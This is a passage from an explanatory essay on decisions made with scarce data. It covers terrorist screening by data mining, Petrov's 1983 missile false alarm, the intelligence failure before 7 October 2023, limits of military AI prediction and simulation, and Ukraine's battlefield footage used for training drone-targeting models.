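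Real stages would probably fall between these extremes. Both stages could flag an aid worker who often flies to a war zone and sends money there if both rely on travel and bank records. The second stage is more likely to be independent if it uses a different kind of information, such as an interview. Senator recommends combining techniques with uncorrelated errors and collecting new data at later stages, but his example assumes independence without showing how to achieve it.

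About half of the terrorists are outside the high-risk group, so the agency can find them only through their links to others. If each member of a five-person cell independently has a 49% chance of being flagged, the agency has about a 97% chance of flagging at least one, which supports Senator's claim about groups. But people in the same cell often have similar backgrounds. If every cell is either entirely inside or entirely outside the high-risk group, the agency will miss about half of all cells, whatever their size. A terrorist who works alone has about an even chance of escaping detection.

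The result also depends on how many terrorists there are. If the population contained 19 instead of 3,000, only about 6% of the high-risk group would be terrorists, even with the two independent stages. If the stages made the same errors, about one flagged person in 1,600 would be a terrorist.

A tester could estimate how many innocent people each stage flags, but not how many terrorists it misses. By the rule of three, to show that a stage misses fewer than 1% of terrorists, a tester would need to run it on about 300 known terrorists without a miss. Showing a miss rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000, which is every terrorist in Senator's example. Even if the 19 hijackers had been independent cases, which they were not, a detector that flagged all of them could still miss up to about 15% of similar attackers.

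### How to find the high-risk group

Harper had already criticised staged screening in 2007, after Kim Taipale, a fellow witness at a Senate hearing, proposed it that January. In *Written Questions for Jim Harper*, his replies to senators after the hearing, Harper (2007) called assuming a high-risk group a form of cheating, because researchers can't assume they know which population contains the terrorists and then take credit for finding it. He also objected that everyone the first stage selects may face further intrusion, so the first stage can harm civil liberties as much as a single test.

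Taipale had proposed using confirmed terrorists to find associates whom an earlier stage had missed. Harper replied that, in a real search, an agency would not know which of the people it had flagged were terrorists. If it kept people on the list because of their links to other suspects, it would soon suspect nearly everyone. An investigator can sometimes confirm that a suspect is a terrorist, which makes that person's links useful, but the search is then subject-based, meaning that it starts from a known person. Harper therefore suspected that any results from such systems came mainly from link analysis.

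Senator's distinction between screening an intelligence database and screening airline passengers partly answers the charge of cheating. People are in the database because somebody already had a reason to suspect them, so terrorists should be more common among them than in the general population. Airline passengers are not already under suspicion, and Senator accepts that physical inspection, questioning or close observation of behaviour may be a better first stage for them. His high-risk group is therefore plausible when an agency already has good intelligence, but that intelligence then supplies much of the information that the pattern would otherwise have to provide.

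### Splitting a rare attack into common parts

Senator largely concedes the argument about training data. He writes that the number of known attacks, including disrupted ones, is "nowhere near the amount needed for statistically valid pattern discovery". He also agrees that predictive data mining is unlikely to be useful as the first step in mass screening, and says that pattern-based methods may remain inadequate for the foreseeable future. But he thinks Jonas and Harper have ruled out only one design, not every use of data mining.

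Senator proposes looking for the parts of an attack instead. Terrorists have to raise money, obtain materials, recruit people and communicate, even for a kind of attack they have never tried. These activities happen often enough to study separately, and an agency can look for suspicious combinations of them. Senator admits that each is usually innocent, so a match should lead only to further inquiry.

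Airport baggage screening shows that this can work when one part of an attack is dangerous in itself. The National Research Council points out that many passengers pack forbidden items, sometimes by mistake, and that an inspector can open a bag to check whether the machine was right. Airports can also plant forbidden items to create more examples. A machine can therefore learn to recognise weapons from thousands of labelled bags without data from any hijacking, but it doesn't learn which passengers intend to use them.

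Detecting an attack from a combination of harmless-looking activities is harder. Suppose an agency believes that an attack requires four activities, each of which 1% of innocent people take part in. If the activities are independent, only about three innocent people in 300 million will do all four. But people who do one may be more likely to do another, as when a chemistry student buys chemicals, travels to conferences and receives money from abroad. If 1% do the first activity and 10% of those remaining at each step also do the next, about 3,000 innocent people will do all four. The agency also needs good reason to believe that these four are the right ones. With so few attacks to learn from, it has to get this knowledge from people who understand how terrorists operate.

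The National Research Council gives two examples of how such knowledge could guide a search. In the first, people who regularly contact one another might each buy an unremarkable amount of a chemical, but together buy enough to do serious harm. In the second, analysts intercept a call from Detroit to Pakistan and interpret it as a coded warning of a bombing like the one in Oklahoma City, but bigger. They then search the records of gardening and home improvement suppliers for purchases of ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that terrorists can use in bombs. These purchases would mean little on their own, but the call gives the analysts a reason to search and indicates which purchases to look for.

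### Forcing attackers to invent

Senator also disputes the claim that a detector built from old attacks is useless because terrorists will try something else. A successful method remains dangerous if others can repeat it, and some attackers may know only one. His example is airport shoe inspections, which continued although no shoe-bomb attempts had been publicised for some time. He argues that without the inspections, terrorists might return to a cheap method they already know.

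To prepare for methods nobody has used yet, he suggests asking a red team, a group that plays the attacker, to invent some. An agency can also search for variants of known attacks, which terrorists may prefer because they require little change, and for new combinations of the parts of old ones. With these techniques, the agency can look for more patterns without waiting for more attacks. But an invented attack has no records of real terrorists preparing it. The National Research Council notes that an algorithm trained on analysts' judgements can at best imitate the analysts and cannot anticipate a pattern they would miss. Christiano's rehearsals for catastrophes have the same limitation.

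New methods also make attacks harder for the attackers. Senator argues that if every attack has to be new, terrorists are always attempting it for the first time and are more likely to make mistakes. If they test parts of the plan in advance, they create repeated activity that an agency can detect. More serious attacks usually need more people, time and contact with outsiders, which creates more chances to discover the plot.

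Terrorists can also learn by testing the defence. Senator takes seriously a method called Carnival Booth, which Chakrabarti and Strauss described in 2002. Suppose an airport searches 8% of passengers, 6% chosen by a computer profile and 2% at random. A terrorist group sends several recruits on harmless flights and sees who gets searched. A recruit whom the profile never selects then faces only the random search. Senator replies that the group needs many recruits, that nervous recruits may attract attention on the test flights, and that the airport can change its profile. Changing the profile works only if the airport does it about as fast as the group can test it.

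He considers a capable person acting alone the most serious problem, because such an attacker has no accomplices to lead investigators to him and may succeed with a new method. The National Research Council takes a similar view of small attacks, which require little planning and leave few records that stand out. It gives the example of the Virginia Tech gunman, who killed a few dozen people in 2007 with guns bought over the counter. A group able to carry out a nuclear attack would need complicated preparations, but would also be skilled at hiding them. The council thinks data mining may be most useful against attacks between these extremes, such as truck bombs that could kill tens or hundreds of people.

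### What the evaluations found

The National Research Council mostly agreed with Jonas and Harper about training data. It concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal" of technology development. It expected pattern-based searches to bring minimal benefits without a training set or a known person or event to start from, but considered subject-based searches clearly useful. It also shared Senator's view that stopping known methods makes terrorists' work harder. It supported further research into data mining as part of a larger system that human analysts would run.

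These judgements rested on few results from working programmes. The National Research Council found little evidence that anyone had effectively evaluated existing programmes for detecting terrorist activity through automated database analysis. Secrecy also makes apparent successes hard to interpret. Officials cited a Jordanian man whom American border officers turned away in 2003 while using the Automated Targeting System, a programme for assessing travellers. About 18 months later, investigators reportedly found his hand cuffed to the steering wheel of a car bomb that had exploded in Baghdad. Harper replied that the officers might have stopped him after an ordinary review of his records, and that an official had said one officer doubted he would comply with his visa. Even if the system had flagged him as a terrorist, one success would not show how many terrorists it had missed or how many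 innocent travellers it had stopped.

Germany carried out a larger test after September 11. According to the National Research Council, the authorities built a profile mainly from the social characteristics of the known attackers. It covered Muslim men aged 18 to 40 who were current or former students, lived legally in Germany and came from one of 26 countries. A search of residents' registers, universities and the register of foreigners produced about 32,000 matches. The authorities compared these with a database of about 4 million people who might have relevant knowledge or access to targets, such as pilots and employees of airports and nuclear plants. This left 1,689 possible "sleepers", terrorists living quietly until called on to act. The police investigated them for a year and found no sleepers.

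The two stages left few enough suspects for the police to investigate, as Senator would later recommend. At his assumed rate of one terrorist per 100,000 people, the 8.3 million people whose data the authorities analysed would have included about 83 terrorists. There may have been far fewer, or none, so finding none does not by itself prove that the profile was wrong. But the police arrested seven suspected members of a terrorist cell in Hamburg, and none of them fitted the profile.

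The German authorities had built their profile around one group of attackers, so they could not tell which characteristics mattered to the plot and which the attackers just happened to share. Harper told the senators that religion and national origin correlate so weakly with terrorism that only a very badly designed programme would use them, and the German profile relied on both. The authorities ended the search in summer 2003 and deleted the databases. In 2006, Germany's Constitutional Court ruled the search unconstitutional.

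## Surprise attack and missile warning: deciding with almost no past cases

The German police had one group of attackers to build a profile from. The people who run missile-warning systems have no examples of the attack they are watching for, because no country has ever launched a nuclear attack with missiles. They have only years of sensor data from normal conditions and a few false alarms. An army that guards a border against surprise attack may have one or two old cases, often from a different war against a different enemy.

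### Five missiles in September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow when a newly installed satellite system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, followed by four more. The report came at a bad time. The United States was openly planning to deploy Pershing II missiles in Europe, and earlier that month the Soviet Union had shot down a Korean airliner with 269 people on board (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000, *False alarm, nuclear danger*). At its peak, the Soviet arsenal had thousands of warheads ready for use at short notice (Podvig, 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*).

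Petrov correctly judged that the report was false. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile launches. According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, he reasoned mainly that the United States would have begun a nuclear war with a barrage large enough to cripple the Soviet Union. The Arms Control Association quotes him as saying that "when people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles". He also distrusted the new satellites and considered the ground radars, which showed nothing, more reliable.

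The radars probably mattered less at first than later. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* says Petrov decided less than five minutes after the alert began, and describes his decision as largely a guess. Radar can detect a missile only once it has risen above the horizon, so the screens could have been empty in those first minutes even during a real attack. The broadcaster RFE/RL reports that the radars still showed no missiles some minutes later, which was better evidence of a false alarm.

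An example with invented figures shows how much the number of missiles could matter. Suppose that, in a million nights as tense as that one, the United States would attack on 100, and the new satellites would report missiles that did not exist on 1,000. An alarm would be real in 100 cases out of 1,100, or about 9%. Now suppose that only one American attack in 100 would begin with as few as five missiles, while all the false alarms involve small numbers. That leaves one real attack among 1,001 small alarms, so the probability falls to 0.1%. If the radars would detect 95% of real attacks by a certain time, and they have detected nothing by then, the probability falls to about 1 in 20,000.

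Engineers can estimate the false-alarm rate by running the satellites for a few years, but they have no past American missile attacks on the Soviet Union from which to estimate what share would begin with five missiles. The sensor data showed five missiles, and Petrov found that number odd because of what he knew about nuclear strategy. An engineer could have written a rule into the software to treat such a small attack as suspect, but nobody could have tested it without data from real attacks.

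The rule could also have been wrong, because five missiles would have been a plausible opening if American planners had intended to destroy a few command posts first. Russian radar operators faced a similar problem in January 1995, when a single weather rocket launched off the coast of Norway looked like the first phase of an American attack. There was also a technical reason for doubt. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) concludes that the system could probably detect a massive attack but could not be relied on to detect individual launches.

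Errors in missile warning also have different consequences from errors in card fraud. If firing nuclear missiles at a country that has not attacked is at least as bad as failing to answer a real attack, the formula that gave Stripe's merchant a 9% threshold for blocking a payment gives a threshold of at least 50% for firing. With the invented numbers, the probability of a real attack was below that threshold, so Petrov should have waited even without considering how many missiles the system reported.

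Accounts differ on how much depended on Petrov. The Arms Control Association says he refused to pass the alert to Moscow, but Peace Magazine reports that the system had already sent it to general staff headquarters automatically. Podvig questions the popular story in a 2022 article for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, which he runs, and thinks it unlikely that Petrov alone prevented a nuclear strike. Petrov's reasoning is still a useful example of how to judge an unprecedented report, although the evidence for it is mostly interviews he gave years later, when he knew he had been right.

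### Signs of attack before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel had been monitoring Gaza with cameras, sensors and intercepted communications. The Israeli military's own inquiries, published in February 2025, and earlier press reports show that officers had seen several signs of an attack and found a harmless explanation for each.

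| Sign | How officers read it |
|---|---|
| Hamas's written plan for a mass assault, which Israel had obtained more than a year earlier | An ambition beyond Hamas's abilities |
| Fighters rehearsing raids near the fence | Routine training |
| Dozens of phones in Gaza switching to Israeli SIM cards the night before | Something that had happened before without an attack |

All three readings rested on the belief that Hamas did not want a full-scale war. Hamas had encouraged this belief by staying out of Israel's fighting with Islamic Jihad, another armed group in Gaza, in 2022 and 2023, and by appearing interested mainly in work permits and economic relief. Israeli planners expected, at worst, a ground attack through about eight points on the border, but Hamas had prepared more than 60 routes. Senior officers discussed the signs during the night but did not order a general alert.

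The SIM cards show how an enemy can influence what a defender regards as normal. Suppose a sign has appeared several times and no attack has followed. A simple estimate of the chance that an attack will follow next time is Laplace's rule of succession:

probability = (attacks that followed + 1) / (times the sign appeared + 2)

After three harmless appearances the estimate is 1/5, or 20%. After 20 it is 1/22, or about 4.5%. An enemy that can produce the sign at will can lower the estimate with little effort by rehearsing. An anomaly detector has the same weakness, because rehearsals become part of the normal behaviour it learns. Some of the harmless labels may also have been wrong. The Israeli inquiries found that Hamas had come close to attacking on three earlier occasions and had put it off. If a sign appeared before one of those postponed attacks, officers would have recorded a real warning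 as a false one.

A low probability of attack can still justify an alert. If a night on alert does a thousandth as much harm as an unopposed attack would, the defender should go on alert whenever the chance of attack is above 0.1%. An estimate of 4.5% is 45 times that threshold. The calculation is harder in practice, because an army that reacts to dozens of different signs may be on alert every week, and tired soldiers stop taking alerts seriously.

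The military had plenty of data about Hamas's preparations, though none from an earlier attack on this scale. It misread that data and took few precautions in case its reading was wrong. More cameras would not have corrected either mistake. The published findings are about how officers and analysts read intelligence, and they give no reason to blame an AI system or to credit one with a warning. The military conducted the inquiries itself, and a panel of former officers who reviewed them later in 2025 judged some of them inadequate.

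### Cheap predictions and scarce judgement

In economics, two goods are complements if people use them together, so when bread gets cheaper, people want more butter. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay apply this idea to AI in war. They argue that machine learning makes prediction cheaper, which raises the value of its two complements. These are good data and clear judgement, which are often lacking in war.

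Prediction and judgement have narrow meanings here. Prediction means filling in missing information from what is available, whether about the future or about what is in a photograph. Judgement means deciding how good or bad each outcome would be. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) gives the example of a weather forecast. A program can give the chance of rain, but whether to take an umbrella depends on how much you mind getting wet and how much you mind carrying it.

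*Artificial Intelligence in War* (Goldfarb and Lindsay, 2020), an earlier version of the argument, sorts military tasks by the data available and the difficulty of the judgement.

| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear goals** | Machines do well: logistics, administration | Automation is risky: targeting errors |
| **Difficult judgement** | People and machines work together: intelligence, planning | People do better: strategy, command |

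An organisation that can state in advance what to do in every case can make one judgement that covers thousands of automated decisions, as a bank does when it sets a threshold for blocking transactions. But when the right action depends on details that nobody can list beforehand, a person has to decide what to do about each prediction. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore expect armies that adopt AI to need better-educated junior staff, since soldiers in the field will have to decide whether to trust a prediction and how much it matters.

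They also expect the enemy to respond. An opponent facing a good prediction system has a reason to change the problem it was built for, or in their words to "go beyond the training set". He may invent tactics that are hard to detect, feed the system false data, or try to divide the people who make the judgements.

Lindsay's later article compares war with eight conditions under which machine learning works well, drawn up by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell. They include large sets of past cases with known outcomes, clear feedback, and a relationship that doesn't change quickly. He finds that war usually fails to meet them. If AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the patterns it has learned will go out of date sooner. Tolerance of error is the easiest condition for an army to meet, because commanders accept that some bombs miss. But they can't accept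 errors in a nuclear operation or a hostage rescue. Lindsay thinks military AI works on stable, well-defined problems within an organisation built to support it.

Petrov's decision does not fit the argument neatly, because it involved prediction as well as judgement. He was predicting, in Goldfarb and Lindsay's sense, when he worked out whether five missiles were likely to be a real attack, although he did it in his head and without past cases. He used judgement when he weighed a false alarm against a missed attack. The Israeli officers also did both. They predicted that Hamas would not attack, and they judged that the remaining risk did not justify a general alert. The cases support the claim that data are scarce where they matter most, but they show that human prediction can fail as well as human judgement.

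### Objections to the argument

Human judgement may become more valuable without becoming better. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that biases, negative emotions and physical limits seriously distort decisions in combat, and that his critics have shown no way to train soldiers out of them. He was answering opponents of autonomous weapons, but his point also applies to Goldfarb and Lindsay. If people judge badly under pressure, an army might do better to set its rules in advance and let a machine follow them. Goldfarb and Lindsay accept that judgement in war is hard. They would have to reply that an army can only set rules for situations it has foreseen. The officers who expected eight entry points, for example, would have written rules for only those eight.

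Armies have also found more uses for AI than the argument might suggest. A US Army corps used Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, to do with about 20 people what took 2,000 in 2003, according to *Beyond Targeting*, a July 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Foreign Policy's *How the Pentagon Can Manage the Risks of AI Warfare* (2026) describes how the American military struck more than 13,000 targets in its war on Iran, using AI to combine intelligence, rank targets and plan strikes. Much of this work involves large amounts of imagery and repeated, similar decisions, so it belongs in the columns of the table where Goldfarb and Lindsay expect machines to help. The figures do not show how many targets were correctly identified, and they have no bearing on whether AI could warn of a surprise attack.

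The argument that sparse battlefield data leave a machine with nothing to work from dates from a time when developers usually trained a model on examples of the task it was to do. It is weaker for a large language model trained on military history, which could probably produce Petrov's reason for doubt without having seen a missile attack. Such a model might also suggest that a quiet enemy is preparing for war, an idea familiar from earlier surprise attacks. But its ideas would come from the same books the officers had read, and it could as easily offer the comforting explanation as the alarming one. There have been too few surprise attacks for a tester to establish how often it would choose correctly.

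### Simulated attacks

Developers who have no real cases can make artificial ones, as in Christiano's rehearsals for catastrophes. A simulator can produce a million simulated missile attacks overnight, but their value depends on how well the developers understand what they are simulating.

Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, distinguish between simulating physical things and simulating people. Engineers know how missiles, tanks, planes and ships move, and they can test a simulation against real ones. A simulator could show a warning satellite thousands of sunlit clouds and thousands of rocket plumes from different angles, to teach it to avoid the mistake of 1983. Nobody has equally good laws for how a government or an armed group decides to attack. Probasco and colleagues therefore recommend extra scrutiny of any system that makes predictions without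 well-understood physical laws and directly relevant data.

A simulator of an enemy's decisions has to be built on somebody's beliefs about the enemy. Suppose planners believe that 90% of nuclear attacks would begin with a large barrage, and they generate a million simulated attacks from that belief. A detector trained on them will learn the 90% figure to within about 0.06 percentage points. If the enemy would begin half of its attacks with a small salvo, the detector is wrong by 40 points. Generating another million attacks would reduce the 0.06-point error but not the 40-point one. Testing the detector on more simulated attacks would not reveal the larger error, because they would come from the same beliefs. In 2022, a simulation of a Hamas attack based on what the Israeli military believed would have had fighters crossing the fence at up to eight points.

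Probasco and colleagues report that "few non-physics-based tactical or operational models have ever been adequately validated", citing a 2022 review of research on battle decision-making by Minguela-Castro, Heradio and Cerrada. Commanders are still given such models to help them think about a campaign, and even an unvalidated model may help them notice something they had overlooked. But it is a poor source of training labels, because a learning program treats every simulated outcome as true.

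Gallitelli's *Artificial Intelligence Enabled Military Decision Making Process* raises the related problem of choosing what to measure. In Vietnam, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by the number of enemy dead, although killing more did not bring victory closer. A program trained on simulated battles scored this way would become good at the wrong task. Gallitelli also discusses COA-GPT, a research system that uses a language model to propose courses of action. Its developers tested it in a modified version of the video game *StarCraft II*, where the game's rules determine which plans work.

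In military exercises, troops use real equipment, so the sensor data include breakdowns, bad weather and confused radio traffic. In wargames, people play the enemy and may try something the designers had not imagined, which makes wargames a better source of surprises than simulators. But they produce cases slowly. An army that runs ten large games a year gets ten cases, played by its own officers, who know that nobody will die. Lindsay notes that armies can collect training data on ranges and in exercises for some tactical situations, but expects systems trained this way to meet many surprises in combat.

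In the 1980s, the computer scientist David Parnas made the classic case against relying on such tests. He resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for an automated defence against ballistic missiles. Its software would have had to recognise warheads and decoys whose characteristics the designers could not know before the battle, and no one could test it under realistic conditions before its first real use. Parnas pointed out that other military software became reliable only because people repaired it in the field. Programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and trucks in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, too short for anyone to find and correct an error.

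Realistic simulations can also be dangerous because the better a simulated attack imitates a real one, the harder it is to recognise as a simulation if it gets into a live warning system. In 1979, software that simulated a Soviet missile attack somehow got into the live system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command. According to the Arms Control Association, officials learned that the alarm was false only after it had begun to move up the chain of command.

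### Synthetic images and fewer labels

Recognising a missile in a photograph is a much narrower task than predicting an attack, but scarce data make it harder too. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a test that Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force disclosed in December 2021. An experimental program did well with data from a sensor that looked for one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. The testers then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, and Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

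Simpson was more worried by the program's confidence in its answers, which remained at 90%. An operator who relied on that figure would expect about 10 errors in 100 identifications but would get about 75. A rule that required 80% confidence before acting would not have prevented these errors. He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm, and said the Air Force should continue to develop such programs.

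The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the public account does not show which of them caused the drop. Simpson did not give the number of images or the program's accuracy under the original conditions. The test dates from 2021, and newer image models may be more accurate when the angle changes. It is still a clear example of a model whose output gave no sign that it was wrong.

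A company that builds self-driving cars can fix a gap like this by filming more pedestrians. It is harder to get pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so researchers increasingly use synthetic training data, which are images they generate from real ones. Given accurate measurements of a launcher, software can draw it from above, in snow or half hidden under trees. This physical kind of simulation works fairly well, but it can't produce a launcher that nobody knows about or a disguise that the enemy has not yet used.

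In 2018 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, announced Learning with Less Labels, a programme to cut the labelled data needed to build a model by a factor of at least a million, and to adapt existing models to new environments with only tens to hundreds of labelled examples. One result was TAGLETS, a system from Brown University that learned to classify images from as few as one or five labelled pictures per category. It drew on a large collection of pictures that people had already labelled for other purposes. DARPA does not seem to have published an overall measurement against the million-fold target.

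In missile warning, a defender with no real attacks to learn from cannot meet even the second target, because that takes tens of examples. TAGLETS could make up for missing labels with pictures of similar objects, but there is no comparable collection of examples of governments deciding whether to start a war.

### AI advice for commanders

Newer military systems combine several kinds of task in one program. Probasco and colleagues list mapping the positions of forces, choosing artillery targets, planning supplies, and giving early warning of preparations for war. The defence contractor Leidos advertises forecasts of instability up to five years ahead. Testers would have to wait until 2031 to check a five-year forecast made today, and by then the developers would probably have replaced the model.

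In April 2025, the same four researchers returned to three of their concerns in CSET's *AI for Military Decision Making*, a fuller report for commanders: whether a system has a clearly defined purpose, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well people and the system work together. The report says traditional intelligence work can be more valuable than an AI prediction because data about combat are limited and analysts can draw on a richer understanding of the situation. It also says that some uncertainty about what an enemy will do can never be removed, just as no number of past coin tosses will reveal the next one.

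Probasco and colleagues suggest that systems should present the evidence behind a forecast. A program could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, rather than give a 90% chance of an uprising. The report is more informative if it includes the number of cases. If unrest followed in nine of ten cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 55% to nearly 100%, assuming the next case resembles the last ten.

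Pfaff (2026), in the US Army War College article *From Reliability to Fit*, explains why the usual tests are of little help here. If a program identifies a vehicle as a tank, someone can check, and the developers can retrain it if it was wrong. If it predicts what an enemy intends, the answer may stay in dispute even afterwards. Results don't always show whether a plan was good, because luck affects them too. Pfaff borrows a distinction between puzzles, which have a right answer that more data can help to find, and mysteries, which do not. He recommends judging whether commanders and their software together notice when conditions have changed and revise their ideas, but he reports no trial in which a unit did this better than one that used ordinary reliability tests.

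He also warns that as the software improves, people who have watched it succeed many times pay less attention to it and lose their own skills, while occasional failures would keep them alert. This inattention is a particular problem for surprise attack, because a warning system can be right every night for 20 years just by reporting that nothing is happening.

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that turning complicated assessments into numerical thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice, and that the pace of AI-assisted operations may leave no time to verify a target. Probasco and colleagues cite a press report that officers used the Israeli targeting systems Lavender and Gospel as an aid with extensive oversight before October 2023, but afterwards stopped checking recommendations one by one. This change in how the military chose targets came after that month's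 attack and had nothing to do with the failure to foresee it.

Some troops instead trust the software too little to use it. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions a DARPA test in which a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, favours restricting AI to narrow uses in which operators already have a good idea of what the answer should look like, so that they can catch its mistakes. This suits supply planning, where an experienced officer will notice if a program sends ten times too much ammunition. But an officer who receives a warning of an attack unlike any before has no such experience to check it against.

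## Drones and jamming in Ukraine: many examples that soon go out of date

A missile-warning crew may serve for decades without seeing an attack, whereas drone crews in Ukraine film attacks all day. DELTA, the software the Ukrainian military uses to track the battlefield, records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit every day, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models*. Goldfarb and Lindsay warned that good data are often lacking in war. Ukraine has plenty of pictures of Russian tanks, but it is more likely to lack examples of whatever the Russians have changed recently.

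### Millions of labelled frames

The largest collections are raw video. OCHI, a non-profit system, gathers video from more than 15,000 Ukrainian drone crews. Its founder told Reuters in 2024 that it had collected two million hours of footage since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). In June 2026, the company Enabled Intelligence was preparing to train models on 500,000 hours of such footage (Hale, 2026).

To train AI to recognise targets, developers usually need someone to mark what the video shows. Avengers Labs, the Ukrainian ministry's platform for training military AI, holds about five million labelled frames (single images with the objects in them marked). Most come from DELTA. They show tanks, artillery, air defences, infantry and aircraft, including the Shahed, an Iranian-designed long-range attack drone that Russia uses against Ukraine. A collection the size of OCHI's, with two million hours of video,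 would contain 180 billion frames at 25 frames a second, about 36,000 times as many.

To teach a model one type of target, developers gather thousands or tens of thousands of images of it, according to UNIAN's *Україна "дарує" союзникам 5 мільйонів відео з війни для навчання ШІ*, a Ukrainian summary of a New York Times report. UNIAN writes of five million videos, but the ministry that runs the platform counts frames.

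Neighbouring frames are often almost identical, so the number of frames overstates how varied the data are. Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, said the labelled images came from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*. If five million frames came from 50,000 flights, each flight supplied 100 on average, many of them showing the same vehicle in the same light. After the first, such frames add little, just as the bank learned little from six frauds that followed one script. A model that has to find tanks in snow therefore needs footage from many separate flights over snow.

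Labels can come much faster than in card fraud, because a person can often see at once whether a picture contains a truck. But they can also be wrong, since both armies use decoys. An annotator who labels an inflatable launcher as a real one trains the model to make the same mistake.

### Who may train on the data

On 12 March 2026, Fedorov announced that Ukraine would let allies train AI models on its battlefield data. *Ukraine's AI Gambit Shows Middle Powers How to Play a Weak Hand* (Steckler and Winter-Levy, 2026) quotes him as saying, "We must outperform Russia in every technological cycle," and describes the data as a source of leverage for Kyiv. A cabinet resolution of the same month set the terms, which exclude companies that are under sanctions, operate in occupied territory, or have owners, managers or businesses in Russia. About 30 Ukrainian defence companies now use Avengers Labs.

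Foreign access has grown in steps. Ukraine announced a data partnership with Germany in April and signed an agreement with Britain on 24 August, according to Antoniuk's *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (2026). In September, the British defence ministry invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses for the platform, especially technology that works when communications or satellite navigation fail (Livingstone, *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies*, 2026). Denmark has since joined Britain, according to LB.ua's *Brave1 Dataroom обєднають з Avengers Labs для розвитку військових ШІ-моделей* (2026).

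LB.ua's late-November article also reports that Ukraine is merging a second platform, Brave1 Dataroom, into Avengers Labs. Brave1 Dataroom runs on Palantir software and specialised in pictures of aerial targets. More than 150 developers joined it and trained almost 400 models for intercepting drones.

Foreign companies get the data free but must license any software they develop with it to the Ukrainian army. They train their models in a sandbox, an isolated computer system from which they cannot download the footage. A model that raises few false alarms and misses few targets there can go into a drone's control system, where soldiers select it from a menu under a name such as "tanks".

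The Ukrainian ministry removes identifying details from the data and releases it after a delay, to protect soldiers who are still fighting. It has not said how long the delay is. A delay of a few months would hardly matter to a British company that wants to recognise tanks, but it could make footage of a new tactic useless before the company sees it.

British companies may also use their models in very different places. According to Antoniuk, the partnership's first technology should protect a British military base from protesters and people gathering intelligence. If it relies on Ukrainian images, its developers will have to check that a model trained on Russian infantry also works on people walking up to a fence in Britain. The pretrained models in *Beyond IID* had trouble with this kind of move to new entities.

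Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026) reports that more than 40 organisations have joined a similar Russian defence ministry platform, which gives drone developers access to combat data. Sputnik is Russian state media, and the figure has no outside confirmation.

### How well the models find targets

The Ukrainian ministry says its detection system, trained on the Avengers Labs data, processes more than 100,000 drone video streams a month and finds 70% of all enemy targets in real time. It does not explain how it tested the 70% figure. The ministry built the system and is looking for partners to use the data, so it has a reason to report a high figure.

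Even in a fair test, it would be hard to count "all" targets, because the software and the people checking it may both miss a well-hidden vehicle. Suppose analysts and the model together find 1,000 vehicles, and the model finds 700 of them. If both missed another 400, the model found only half of the 1,400 vehicles present. Card issuers have the same problem when they measure a fraud detector before cardholders have disputed the fraudulent charges.

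The 70% figure also leaves out false alarms. The head of a company that used the platform claims that false signals were below 5%, according to Fakti.bg's *Ukraine Provides Its Allies with 5 Million Military Videos*, but he was describing results in training, not at the front. His claim is also ambiguous. If it means that 5% of the model's alarms are false, the model's precision is 95%. But it could mean that the model wrongly flags 5% of images with no target in them. In that case, if one image in 100 contains a target and the model finds 70% of those, it would flag 70 real targets and 495 empty scenes out of 10,000 images, for a precision of about 12%.

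An operator watching a screen can dismiss most of those 495 alarms in a few seconds each, but a drone that attacks without human approval could kill someone each time. Most AI drones in use still need a person to confirm the target, although UNIAN reports that both armies have used small numbers of fully autonomous ones.

The ministry also claims, in *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, that one developer's technology can automate 95% of the process of intercepting a drone. That figure is the share of the work done by software, and a system could reach it and still miss most of its targets. Some of the people who promote these systems also stand to make money from them. Fedorov has left office and set up a fund to bring a fully autonomous AI weapon to the battlefield next year, and the fund's main investor is Alex Karp, the head of Palantir.

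### From radio links to optical fibre

Early in the war, pilots usually steered small attack drones by radio while watching the camera feed. Many heavier drones navigated by satellite. Jamming, which drowns a signal in radio noise, can disrupt both. Russian and Ukrainian forces began to expand jamming on a large scale in late 2022, according to an analysis, cited by ThePrint, from the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank.

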